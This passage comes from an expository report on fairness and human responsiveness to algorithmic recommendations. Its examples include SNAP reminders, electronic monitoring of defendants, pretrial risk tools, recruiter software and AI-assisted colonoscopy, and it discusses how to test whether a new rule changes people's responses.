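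Finally, the analyst compares τ and κ by group among the people the rule would select at each possible budget. Group-wide averages can mislead because they include many people who would never get a reminder. If the selected people differ mainly in κ, the agency should look at its outreach. If they differ mainly in τ, the problem is the benefit itself, which a local office usually can't change.

### Food-benefit reminders in San Francisco

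Zhou applied this audit to a San Francisco pilot in which SNAP clients could sign up for a text message about their yearly eligibility interview. The message is R, completing the interview is D, and the household's food benefits over the next year are Y. Zhou compared white recipients with all other recipients, who made up about 80% of the total.

Nonwhite recipients more often had a large estimated benefit from completing the interview. White recipients were more often highly responsive to a text message, though Zhou describes this difference as relatively weak. The rank correlation between benefit and responsiveness was 0.68 among white recipients and 0.45 among nonwhite recipients, where 1 would mean that both measures rank people in the same order. The people who stood to gain most were therefore less reliably the most responsive among nonwhite recipients than among white recipients.

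Among the people the best-total rule would select, the benefit was similar in both groups, but nonwhite recipients were less responsive across a wide range of budgets. Zhou concludes that unequal responsiveness caused nearly all of the gap in the value of reminders. Possible reasons include language, childcare and transport, but the data can't distinguish between them.

People chose whether to sign up for the reminder, although Zhou calls the source a randomised trial. Those who did may have been more organised, or more worried about losing their benefits, in ways the records don't show. If this selection differed by race, the estimated gap in κ could partly reflect who signed up.

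Relying on sign-ups also targeted the reminders poorly. The rank correlation between a household's predicted chance of signing up and its estimated benefit was −0.28, so the households with the most to gain were somewhat less likely to ask for a message. Zhou estimates that sending messages by encouragement score, s, would do substantially better than sign-ups in both groups once the budget covers about a quarter of recipients. Those estimates are probably too optimistic, because Zhou evaluated the rules partly on the same records used to choose them, after results on separate records were unstable.

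Zhou also calculates how many more reminders nonwhite recipients would need for equal gains, but this calculation is harder to accept. Reminding the top 50% of white recipients gains an average of $12.22 per person reminded, and Zhou matches this with the top 72% of nonwhite recipients. This average falls as reminders go further down the ranking, so if nonwhite recipients still average $12.22 at 72%, they must gain at least as much as white recipients when 50% of each group is reminded. Taken literally, the figures don't support reminding a larger share of nonwhite recipients to equalise gains.

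### Ignoring features that predict only responsiveness

Some features predict whether people will act but not how much they will benefit. A patient's postcode, for instance, may predict whether she can get to a clinic but not whether the medicine will work. If postcodes also differ by race, a rule that uses them to decide who gets reminders will send fewer to one racial group, even when both would benefit equally from the medicine.

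Zhou simulated this situation with a budget covering 30% of people. The first rule below uses every feature, and the second ignores the feature that predicts only responsiveness.

| | All features | Responsiveness-only feature ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the rule | 0.2159 | 0.2128 |
| Gap in recommendations | 0.1232 | 0.0088 |
| Gap in actions | 0.0652 | 0.0328 |

The second rule almost eliminates the gap in recommendations and loses only 1.4% of the value, but it halves the gap in actions rather than closing it. One group still responds more to each recommendation, by 10.7 percentage points on average. About 30% of each group gets a recommendation, so this difference alone would produce a gap in actions of about 3.2 points, close to the 3.3 that remain.

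Ignoring a feature can sacrifice much more of the gain. In the English-letter example, an agency that ignored language would send 450 letters to each group and lose 25% of the maximum gain. Zhou's simulated people varied a lot in how much they would benefit, so a rule could do well by ranking them on benefit alone. The approach works best when the feature mostly shows which group someone belongs to and does little to predict who will respond within the group.

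### Electronic monitoring in Cook County

When the action is a burden, a gap in actions means one group carries more of it. Zhou studied supervised release with electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois. The court's tool uses a grid of two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new offence, to determine which defendants to recommend for stricter supervision. The outcome Y is whether a defendant misses court, so a lower figure is better.

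The public records cover defendants' ages, charges, scores, recommendations, supervision and court appearances. Zhou used only the records of defendants whom judges had released. Zhou then looked for a better grid within the limits described earlier on its shape and on how judges might respond to untried flags. The new grid could recommend stricter supervision for at most 18% of defendants, the current share.

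The search treated a missed court date as five times as bad as supervising one person, so supervising someone is worthwhile only if it lowers their chance of missing court by more than 20 percentage points, which is a demanding standard.

| Rule | Gap in supervision between nonwhite and white defendants |
|---|---|
| Current grid | 0.0572 (observed) |
| Best single grid | 0.0246 (worst case) |
| Best grids split by age | 0.0229 (worst case) |
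| Grids split by age, with a penalty for the gap | 0.0217 (worst case) |

The best single grid more than halves the gap, even though it was chosen without any penalty for inequality. Adding a penalty didn't change the grid, because a single grid is too simple to offer much choice. Rules that split defendants by age give the designer more options, and they tend to withhold flags from older defendants with a low risk of a new offence.

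Comparing an observed gap with a worst-case one is cautious, since the new gap should be smaller than the table shows if the assumptions hold. When Zhou allowed judges some private information, the worst case rose only slightly, to 0.0263. But a gap can also shrink because the court supervises fewer people overall. If the share supervised fell from 20% to 10% in one group and from 10% to 5% in another, the gap would halve, but the first group would still be twice as likely to be supervised. A court should look at both groups' rates before calling a smaller gap fairer.

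These results are estimates from past records, and no court has tried the new grids. Zhou calls the analysis exploratory, partly because the records group the scores into broad bands and don't show how intensive each defendant's supervision was.

### When the decision-maker responds unequally

In San Francisco, the people receiving the benefit responded unequally. When an algorithm advises a judge or manager, the judge or manager may respond differently depending on whom the advice is about.

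Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this with 554 people recruited online. Each person read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested if released. A random subset also saw the prediction of a risk tool that did not use race or gender. Green and Chen measured the tool's influence as how far seeing its prediction moved people's estimates towards it, as a share of the gap between the prediction and the estimates of people who didn't see it. If people without the tool estimated 30%, the tool predicted 50%, and people who saw the prediction estimated 40%, the tool's influence would be 0.5.

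When the tool's prediction was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When its prediction was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a relative difference of 25.9%. People who saw the tool also gave estimates higher than its prediction in 30% of cases for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

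Race itself seems to explain only some of this. After Green and Chen accounted for other features of the case, race still predicted the tool's influence, but not how far people departed from the tool's prediction. Those departures were related to features such as earlier arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The tool had already counted these features, so people were counting them twice, and telling people not to consider race would not fix that.

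The participants were not judges, and the effect on their final estimates was small. When the tool's prediction was higher than people's own, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The tool also improved accuracy by a similar proportion for both groups. A tool can therefore improve accuracy similarly for two groups while influencing estimates unequally, which is another reason to measure how people respond to it.

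In Kentucky, real judges received the same lenient recommendation for every defendant with a low or moderate risk score. In the 2024 version of the study, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. White defendants were 9.3 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because a larger share of white defendants had qualifying scores.

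The Intercept (2020) quotes the researcher Megan Stevenson's explanation that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Albright's analysis points mostly to differences between judges instead. About three-quarters of the racial difference disappeared once the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the recommendation, and what remained was not statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for all defendants, by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in the Black share of their caseload. It isn't clear why, and the link was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural. The abstract and introduction of Albright's 2025 version no longer mention the racial comparison, so it is best treated as tentative.

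The two explanations call for different remedies. If individual judges interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's race, a court could change how it presents the label. If some judges ignore the recommendation, the court has to find out why. An audit that estimates κ only by race would show the same gap in both cases. Public court data often don't identify the judge, so it is hard to tell which explanation applies.

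### Leaving group out of the prediction

When software makes the decision, leaving out gender ensures that a man and a woman with the same other features get the same result. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that leaving out gender can have the opposite effect when the software advises a biased person.

For example, an evaluator expects men to score 60 on a maths test and women to score 50, when both groups average 56. If the software reports only the overall average of 56, she learns that her guesses were a point too low on average, but she has no reason to doubt the difference she expects between men and women. She may raise her guesses to 61 and 51, which leaves the gap at 10. If the software reports separate averages for men and women, and she gives them the same weight as her original guesses, her new guesses are 58 and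 53, and the gap falls to 5.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people estimated test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. Women did better on the test. When the averages combined men and women, participants predicted on average that men would do better. When men and women had separate averages, the predicted gap was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers call these results preliminary. Participants misjudged how education and age relate to maths scores for each gender, but they didn't generally rate women below men with similar profiles.

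This seems to conflict with Zhou's simulation, where leaving out a feature narrowed the gap. The difference is that the simulated people respond to a given recommendation in a fixed way, while the evaluator learns from the software's output. Gillis and colleagues accept that there may be other reasons to leave out protected characteristics, and the law may forbid using them.

### Fairness whatever people follow

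An organisation introducing its first algorithm has no record of how people respond to it. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) look for "compliance-robustly fair" recommendations, which cannot make decisions less fair than they were before, whichever ones people follow.

An algorithm can recommend equal outcomes for two groups and still widen the gap between them if people follow only some of its recommendations. Suppose a manager would hire 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women unaided, and an algorithm recommends hiring ten more men and twenty more women, for 60 of each. If she follows only the advice about men, she hires 60 men and 40 women, and the gap doubles from 10 to 20. If the algorithm had recommended only ten more women, enough to close the original gap, the gap could not have grown, however many of them she accepted.

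Ge, Bastani and Bastani show that it may be impossible for recommendations to be compliance-robustly fair, fair on their own, and more accurate than the unaided person. For example, suppose that everyone the manager hires is a good worker, and that only four of the women she rejects are. Recommending those four women improves accuracy and can only narrow the gap, but the algorithm then recommends 50 men and 44 women. To equalise the numbers without recommending more men, it would have to add six women who are not good workers, reject six good men, or do some of both. Each option corrects four errors but adds six, so the recommendations would be less accurate than the manager's own decisions.

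They conclude that it may be better to drop the requirement that recommendations look fair on their own. That would be awkward for an employer who has to defend the algorithm to a regulator, because the list of recommendations is much easier to inspect than the decisions it leads to. Zhou's approach is less restrictive because it uses records of how people have responded, but its forecasts depend on people continuing to respond that way.

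### The objection from total benefit

The main objection to favouring people who are hard to reach is that it helps fewer people overall. In the letters example, equalising renewals reduces the number of extra households with enough to eat from 72 to 48. The 48 English-speaking households that lose out are as hungry as the 24 Spanish-speaking ones that gain.

Zhou's solution for limiting a gap in actions makes this trade-off explicit. It lowers τ by a fixed amount in the group with more action and raises it in the other, then multiplies by κ as usual. With 900 letters and groups of equal size, the amount that allows equal renewals is 0.133, because

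0.20 × (0.40 − 0.133) = 0.10 × (0.40 + 0.133).

The agency is acting as if a renewal were worth 0.53 to a Spanish-speaking household and 0.27 to an English-speaking one. Anyone who supports equal renewals should be prepared to defend counting a Spanish-speaking household's renewal about twice as much as an English-speaking household's.

That is sometimes easy to defend. If the Spanish-speaking households are poorer, a renewal may well help them twice as much, and the original τ was wrong to treat the groups alike. An agency that measures benefit in dollars will tend to make this mistake, because a dollar of food benefits matters more to a household with less money. Low responsiveness may also come from barriers the agency created, such as letters in the wrong language. Ranking households by s then favors those easiest to reach and repeats the disadvantage every year.

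The loss of total benefit can also be small, as in the simulation, where it was 1.4%. Zhou also analysed Oregon's health insurance lottery, which randomly invited low-income adults to apply for public insurance. White people were more likely to take up insurance than others with the same expected increase in doctor visits. Zhou estimates that choosing whom to invite differently could cut the racial gap in enrolment by about 6 percentage points. This would reduce total benefit by at most the equivalent of one doctor visit per 100 people, on a scale that counts a visit as twice as valuable as enrolling. In Cook County, the gap narrowed without anyone deliberately giving up total benefit, apparently because nobody had previously used data to choose the thresholds.

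Public opinion gives some support for accepting a loss. Zhou cites a 2023 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which people favoured more equitable outreach for SNAP, including spending more to reach groups that are harder to enrol. But Zhou notes that people may see separate group budgets as unfair, and suggests that investing in outreach may work better than restricting who gets reminders. If a Spanish translation raised κ to 0.20, the agency could send 450 letters to each group and gain 36 from each, matching the original maximum of 72 without favouring either group.

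## Checking whether a new rule changes the response

The new rule could itself lower responsiveness, κ, in several ways, and a forecast that assumes a fixed response would then be too optimistic.

### How a new rule can change the response

A flag becomes weaker evidence of risk when a court extends it to lower-risk defendants. Suppose a court flags 100 defendants, of whom 60 would miss court without supervision. If it flags another 100, of whom 30 would miss court, the share of flagged defendants who would miss court falls from 60% to 45%. A judge who sees only the flag and supervises anyone more likely than not to miss court would switch from supervising all flagged defendants to supervising none. Real judges know more about each defendant, so the drop in supervision would probably be smaller. It would be smaller still if the risk score appeared beside the flag, because judges could tell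 the original group from the new one.

People also learn where an algorithm goes wrong. Suppose an algorithm gets 80 of 100 cases right and errs on the 20 in which the defendant has an out-of-state record. A judge who has noticed this decides those 20 herself, gets 15 right and follows the advice in the rest, for a total of 95 correct decisions. An update then fixes the out-of-state cases but introduces 15 errors elsewhere. The algorithm alone now gets 85 right, but if the judge still decides the out-of-state cases herself and follows the advice in the rest, the total is only 80. Bansal and colleagues described this trade-off between accuracy and compatibility in 2019. The judge may eventually notice the new pattern, so her response in the first month may not last either.

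Better advice can lead people to put in less effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either check an application carefully or rely on software. In a simplified version, checking always gives the right answer, but she checks only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. If the software is right 75% of the time, she checks and makes no mistakes. If developers improve it to 85%, checking would add only 15 points, so she stops, and 15% of the decisions are wrong.

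Overruling the advice can become more burdensome, for instance if a hospital starts reviewing every case in which a doctor overrode the software. People who rely on software for long enough may also get worse at working without it.

### The Lucas critique

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data, such as the link between inflation and unemployment, don't reliably predict the effects of a new policy, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. Econometricians call a relationship policy-invariant if it stays the same when the policy changes. The fixed-response assumption treats people's response to each recommendation as policy-invariant.

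A simple example from *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) can show how badly a forecast may fail. A judge and an algorithm each have a private clue about a defendant, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. If released, the defendant will offend whenever the numbers add up to at least 1. Suppose a wrongful release and a needless detention are equally bad, and the judge knows how the algorithm works.

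At first the algorithm recommends detention when its number is above 0.5. The judge knows that its number averages 0.75 in those cases, so when it recommends detention, she releases the defendant only if her own number is at most 0.25. The court then lowers the threshold to 0.3, so the algorithm recommends detention in 70% of cases. Its number now averages 0.65 in those cases, so she releases the defendant if her own number is at most 0.35.

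| | Old rule | New rule, forecast | New rule, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released after advice to detain | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Released after advice to release | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| Released overall | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The court expected ten more detentions per 100 defendants and got none. The judge also makes slightly more mistakes, 14.5% instead of 12.5%, because the recommendations are now less informative. But κ is 0.50 under both rules, so a court that monitored only κ would think nothing had changed. The court needs to check the response to each recommendation separately.

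In this example, the judge still weighs the two kinds of mistake as she did before, and her clue still relates to the outcome in the same way. An analyst who knew both could have predicted the new release rates, but would have needed a reliable model of the judge. The simple forecast would have been right if the judge had not known about the change or had ignored it.

### When advice becomes a reference point

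The judge in this example treats advice only as information. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a judge who feels worse about a mistake if she made it against the algorithm's advice. One reason is that she may have to explain herself if she releases someone against advice and he offends. The other is that, according to prospect theory, people compare results with a reference point and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the recommended action sets the reference point.

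Let j be the harm from detaining someone who would not have offended, and f the harm from releasing someone who does. Without advice, the judge should release a defendant if his chance of offending is at most

j / (j + f).

If releasing him against advice would add a personal cost of Δ whenever he offends, she releases him only if his chance of offending is at most

j / (j + f + Δ).

With j at 1 and f at 3, the judge should release a defendant whose chance of offending is below 25%. If a mistake against advice feels twice as bad, Δ is 3 and advice to detain lowers this limit to 14%. Suppose she thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of offending, having already taken the recommendation into account. She should release him, but after advice to detain she won't. Advice to release raises the limit to 40% if a needless detention against that advice also feels twice as bad.

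This reluctance makes people follow advice more often and use their private information less. The next table uses the earlier example with two clues, equal harms and a threshold of 0.5.

| How a mistake against advice feels | Follows the advice | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Like any other mistake | 75% | 12.5% |
| Twice as bad | 83% | 13.9% |
| Five times as bad | 92% | 18.1% |
| Unbearable | 100% | 25.0% |

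The judge alone would be wrong in 25% of cases, and so would the algorithm. Together they can halve that rate, but in the last row her clue no longer affects any decision, so the error rate returns to 25%. If the algorithm's clue were also weaker than hers, she would make more mistakes with advice than without it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can happen whatever recommendation rule the designer picks.

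An organisation can therefore change the response without altering the algorithm. If a court began to audit overrides, and mistakes made against advice came to feel twice as bad to judges, κ would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 in this example. Decisions would become worse, so the increase would not show that judges had learned to trust good advice.

Judges probably risk more by releasing someone against a recommendation than by detaining someone against one. They seldom face criticism for detaining someone against advice, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under some technical conditions, a designer should respond to a small reluctance to overrule detention recommendations by recommending detention less often.

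Another option is to make no recommendation in the middle third of cases. In the example, this reduces wrong decisions from 12.5% to 8.3% if the judge feels no reluctance, and from 13.9% to 9.0% if mistakes made against advice feel twice as bad to her as other mistakes. The gain is larger for the reluctant judge because she can also decide the middle cases without worrying about contradicting the algorithm. If the algorithm shows a risk score, withholding borderline scores always loses information, so in this model it can help only if people feel some reluctance.

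### Evidence on stability

A response can also drift while the rule stays the same, for example when radiologists tire over a morning. Drift makes old estimates unreliable, but it is not evidence that a new rule will change the response.

Zhou describes judges as "set in their ways" based partly on interviews in Pennsylvania. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in July 2020. For defendants with a low or high risk of reconviction, the tool suggests ordering a pre-sentence report by printing "Additional Information" on a form. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The state sentencing commission also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Some judges didn't know where the recommendation appeared, and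 one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool was in use.

This is good evidence of a very low κ, but only under one rule. Judges who don't read a recommendation probably won't react if it goes to different defendants, so the fixed-response assumption may well hold, but then a better rule achieves nothing. Judges might also respond differently if the tool were redesigned. After public criticism, the commission had stopped the tool from showing risk scores, and over half of the judges told Pruss that they would have preferred different information. Low use is not unique to Pennsylvania. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) also describes judges as frequently ignoring pretrial tools.

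The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is stronger evidence that people's responses are fairly stable across designs, because the responses measured under one design predicted the results of five designs closely, though not perfectly. But participants judged only 30 statements each, which gave them little time to form habits or lose skills.

In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright found that judges became more lenient once the law added recommendations to the risk levels. A forecast based on how judges had responded to risk levels alone would have missed this. But adding a recommendation is a much bigger change than moving a threshold.

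Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same state, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law substantially changed bail-setting at first, but that the change eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits. The law stayed the same during this time, so the erosion was drift. It still matters to a designer because an estimate of κ from the first two years may be too high for later years.

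Dell'Acqua tested how better advice affects effort by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Randomly assigned groups received no software, software that was right about 75% of the time, software that was right about 85% of the time, or almost perfect predictions. Recruiters read in the instructions how accurate their software was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The table omits the group with almost perfect predictions, and its figures for the other two software groups are adjusted estimates.

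| | No software | 75% accurate | 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the better software spent far less time on each application than those with the weaker software. Dell'Acqua assigned the software at random, so this difference is a response to the rule and not drift. But the two groups did not differ reliably in how often they clicked to see more about an applicant, so recruiters with the better software may have looked at the same information more quickly.

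The evidence that better software led to worse decisions is weaker. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was only 0.2 points (p = 0.06). If recruiters with the better software had followed all of its advice, they would have been right about 85% of the time, much more often than they were. They must have rejected a lot of good advice, so carelessness can't be their only problem.

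The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues also found that people responded to the rule, since their accuracy on the same class of image depended on how much of their queue that class filled. Like the recruitment study, it compared very different conditions. None of these studies moved one threshold of a working tool by one step and then checked whether people still responded the same way.

### Skill after using AI

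The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

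The study compared two three-month periods, so something other than the software may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. The heavier workload could explain some or all of the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

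| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their rate was almost the same as at the start, once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The unadjusted rate was higher, which seems to be because some of them performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%, so a moderate loss of skill is possible, but one as large as in Poland is less likely.

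The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish centres kept using it for other patients. Doctors may pay less attention in an unassisted examination when they will have the software for the next one. Training could matter too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people.

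Skill loss of this kind would come from using the software at all, not from a change in its rule. It would mainly affect designs that defer or withhold advice, because these depend on how well people decide without a recommendation.

### How large a change would cancel the gain

A designer can calculate in advance how much responsiveness a new rule can lose and still be an improvement. Suppose a court flags 300 defendants with κ = 0.40, and supervision raises the chance of returning to court by τ = 0.10. The flags lead to 300 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 12 extra court appearances. If the court flags 200 more defendants, for whom it expects κ = 0.30, this should add 6 appearances, for a total of 18.

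| Fall in κ for everyone | Original 300 | Additional 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| One quarter | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| One third | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| One half | 6 | 3 | 9 |

If wider flagging reduces κ by more than a third in both groups, the court would do better to keep the old rule. If κ falls only in the original group, the change is worthwhile until that group's responsiveness has halved. The general formula for a fall that affects everyone is

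largest fall the court can afford = added gain / (old gain + added gain).

Even a small change can leave the court worse off by this measure. If the court flags only 20 more defendants, the expected gain is 0.6 appearances, and a fall in κ of 0.6 / 12.6, or about 5%, would cancel it. A small change probably affects the response less, but the expected gain is also smaller. Its advantage is that a mistake does little harm. If κ fell by 10% after those 20 extra flags, the court would lose less than one appearance compared with the old rule.

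### Running two rules side by side

The direct test is to assign the old and new rules at random and compare responses to the same recommendation in the same kind of case. Under the fixed-response assumption, P(D = 1 | R = 1, x) and P(D = 1 | R = 0, x) are each the same under both rules. In the court example, both rules flag defendants like the original 300. If the assumption holds, judges will supervise the same share of them under either rule, and likewise for defendants whom neither rule flags. The 200 additional defendants can be used instead to check the forecast that their κ would be 0.30.

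The online hiring experiment suited this test because its predictive and complementary algorithms gave identical advice about four of the five personality types. An analyst could therefore compare how the two groups of participants handled applicants of those types.

A court should assign each judge or courtroom to one rule instead of assigning rules case by case, because a judge who sees flags from both rules mixed together can't learn what a flag means under either one. The court should also tell judges about the change as it would in a full rollout, because a response that lasts only while nobody knows about the new rule doesn't help with planning. Judges under different rules may also talk to each other, and the court can reduce this problem by assigning one rule to each courthouse.

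Suppose judges would supervise 70% of the original group if they were flagged and 30% if they were not. If κ fell by a third because judges took flags less seriously, they would supervise 57% of flagged defendants. If cases were independent, the court would need about 200 flagged defendants under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. But judges differ in strictness, so cases before the same judge are not independent. With 20 cases per judge and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the court would need about 400 flagged defendants, spread across 20 judges, under each rule.

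For the smaller change, which a 5% fall in κ would cancel, the same test would need more than 9,000 flagged defendants under each rule, even if their cases were independent. A single court can't realistically do this. It could join other courts, test a larger expansion for a limited time to see how sensitive judges are, or accept the small risk.

Comparing outcomes directly takes even more data. Six extra appearances among 500 defendants is a difference of 1.2 percentage points. If about 70% of defendants return to court, detecting that difference would require about 23,000 defendants under each rule. The test of responses is more practical, but it can miss a change in which defendants the judges supervise. When Colorado's child protection workers had a risk score, they investigated about as many families as they did without one, but chose different families. The court should therefore collect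 data on outcomes as well, even if it can use them only to rule out serious harm.

Running both rules at once also separates drift from a response to the new rule. If judges supervise fewer flagged defendants under both rules, the cause is probably something that affects both groups, such as a shortage of supervision officers. Only the difference between the groups reflects the new rule. The test should run long enough for judges to learn the new pattern of flags, and the analyst should compare the early months with the later ones.

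### Rolling out a rule in stages

The court can first run the new rule on current cases without showing judges the results, to find out how many recommendations would change and for whom. It can then try the rule with a small random group of judges and expand in steps. Some judges should keep the old rule until the end so that the court can distinguish responses to the new rule from drift that would have happened anyway.

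| What to monitor | Comparison | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of defendants whom both rules flag | New rule and old rule | Flags have lost or gained influence |
| Supervision of defendants whom neither rule flags | New rule and old rule | Judges now read more into the lack of a flag |
| Time spent on each case | New rule and old rule | Effort has changed |
| Results when judges override the advice | New rule and old rule | Judges are using private information better or worse |
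| Decisions made without advice | The same judges over time, and judges who don't use the tool | Skills have changed |

Before comparing the rules, the court should use the break-even point to decide when it will stop. In the example, that point is a fall of 13 percentage points in the supervision of the original group. Suppose that after 400 flagged defendants under each rule, judges have supervised 70% under the old rule and 60% under the new one. If κ for the additional defendants has fallen in proportion, the best estimate is that the new rule still gains 1.5 appearances, instead of the 6 that the court expected. But even if the cases are independent, the margin of error for the fall runs from 3 to 17 points, which includes the break-even point. The court should expand the rule if the whole range is below 13 points and withdraw it if the whole range is above 13, so it should do neither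 yet.

Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the court tests for any difference between the rules ten times at regular intervals, using the usual 5% level each time, it has about a 19% chance of finding one when none exists. It should either plan fewer checks or require stronger evidence at each. Clear signs of serious harm, such as a sudden rise in violent offences among released defendants, should trigger an immediate review even if no check is scheduled.

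Withdrawing the rule may not restore the old response. Judges who have learned to discount flags may keep discounting them after the court returns to the old threshold, and doctors who have lost some skill will need time to recover it. The first stage should therefore involve as few people as the test allows.

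## Changing how people respond

An organisation can also try to change how people respond. In the earlier example with 1,000 poorer and 1,000 better-off households, reminders to renew food benefits did more good in total when they went to the better-off group, which responded four times as often. Suppose many poorer households ignore the reminder because they can't get to the renewal appointment, and the agency offers help such as evening appointments or transport. Their responsiveness, κ, rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Renewing helps them as much as before, so 1,000 reminders now leave an extra 50 poorer households with enough to eat, up from 25. The same number of reminders would do this for only 40 better-off households, so the agency would now do more good by sending them to the poorer group.

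### Retargeting reminders or paying for help

Sending the same letters to different addresses costs almost nothing, but help with appointments costs money. Suppose a reminder costs $1 and the help adds $10 for each household offered it.

| What the agency pays for | Cost | Extra households with enough to eat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reminders to poorer households | $1,000 | 25 |
| 1,000 reminders to better-off households | $1,000 | 40 |
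| 1,000 reminders to poorer households, with help | $11,000 | 50 |
| Reminders to all 2,000 | $2,000 | 65 |
| Reminders to all 2,000, with help for the poorer ones | $12,000 | 90 |

An agency that now sends 1,000 reminders to the poorer households could send them to the better-off ones instead, and 15 more households would have enough to eat. If it kept the reminders where they are and paid for help, the gain would be 25, but the extra 10 households would cost $10,000, or $1,000 each. An agency that can afford more reminders should first send them to everyone, because adding the poorer households costs only $40 for each one that ends up with enough to eat. Paying for help would then add another 25 households for $10,000, or $400 each. Help is better value in this case because it no longer takes reminders away from the better-off group.

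If the agency would pay v for one more household with enough to eat, then

highest price worth paying for help = v × (value of a reminder with help − value of the best other use of that reminder).

If v is $600, this is $6 per household when reminders are scarce (600 × (0.050 − 0.040)) and $15 when everyone gets one (600 × (0.050 − 0.025)). Help that costs $10 per household is therefore worth buying only when everyone gets a reminder.

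These figures assume that households persuaded by the help benefit as much as those persuaded by a letter alone. They also assume that the help works only alongside a letter. If the help were a phone line open to anyone, more households might renew without a letter, and κ could stay at 0.05 while total renewals rose. The agency should therefore compare four randomly assigned groups: no letter or help, a letter only, help only, and both. To distinguish a renewal rate of 40% from one of 35%, it needs about 1,500 households in each group.

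### More compliance or better compliance

The agency can count every extra renewal as progress because it knows that renewing helps. When a judge or manager follows advice, it replaces her own decision, so more compliance helps only where the advice is better than that decision. The manager who had interviewed 100 applicants followed half the time when the recommendation was to hire, and her firm gained 14. Persuading her to follow it every time would have reduced the gain to 10.

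Persuading people to follow more of an algorithm's advice may achieve little, even when the advice is better on average than their own judgment. In the earlier example, a person and an algorithm disagree in 25 of 100 cases. If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, she gets 77.5 cases right on average. Always following the advice would add only 2.5, while learning which advice to follow could add 12.5.

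An online game shows how widely compliance and performance can diverge. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, had players run a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server to finish the orders in as few steps as possible. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the best strategy then requires the server to cook twice, despite being slow at it.

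The researchers looked for a one-line tip that would help these players. They first used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to find a very good strategy. They then estimated how much time each move would add or save later in the game, and compared these estimates with the moves of the slowest quarter of earlier players. The algorithm chose the simple rule that would save those players the most time.

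In the harder version, 1,011 people played with the algorithm's tip, one of two others, or none. Of the people who saw the algorithm's tip, "server should cook twice", 19% played perfectly in the last round, against less than 1% in every other group. Experienced players' tip, that the server should cook only once, was wrong, but more people followed it, probably because it seemed more sensible. The third tip, that the sous-chef should plate twice, came from a simpler algorithm that looked for the most common difference between players' moves and the best strategy. It was correct, but people did worse with it than with no tip, apparently because they didn't know what else to change.

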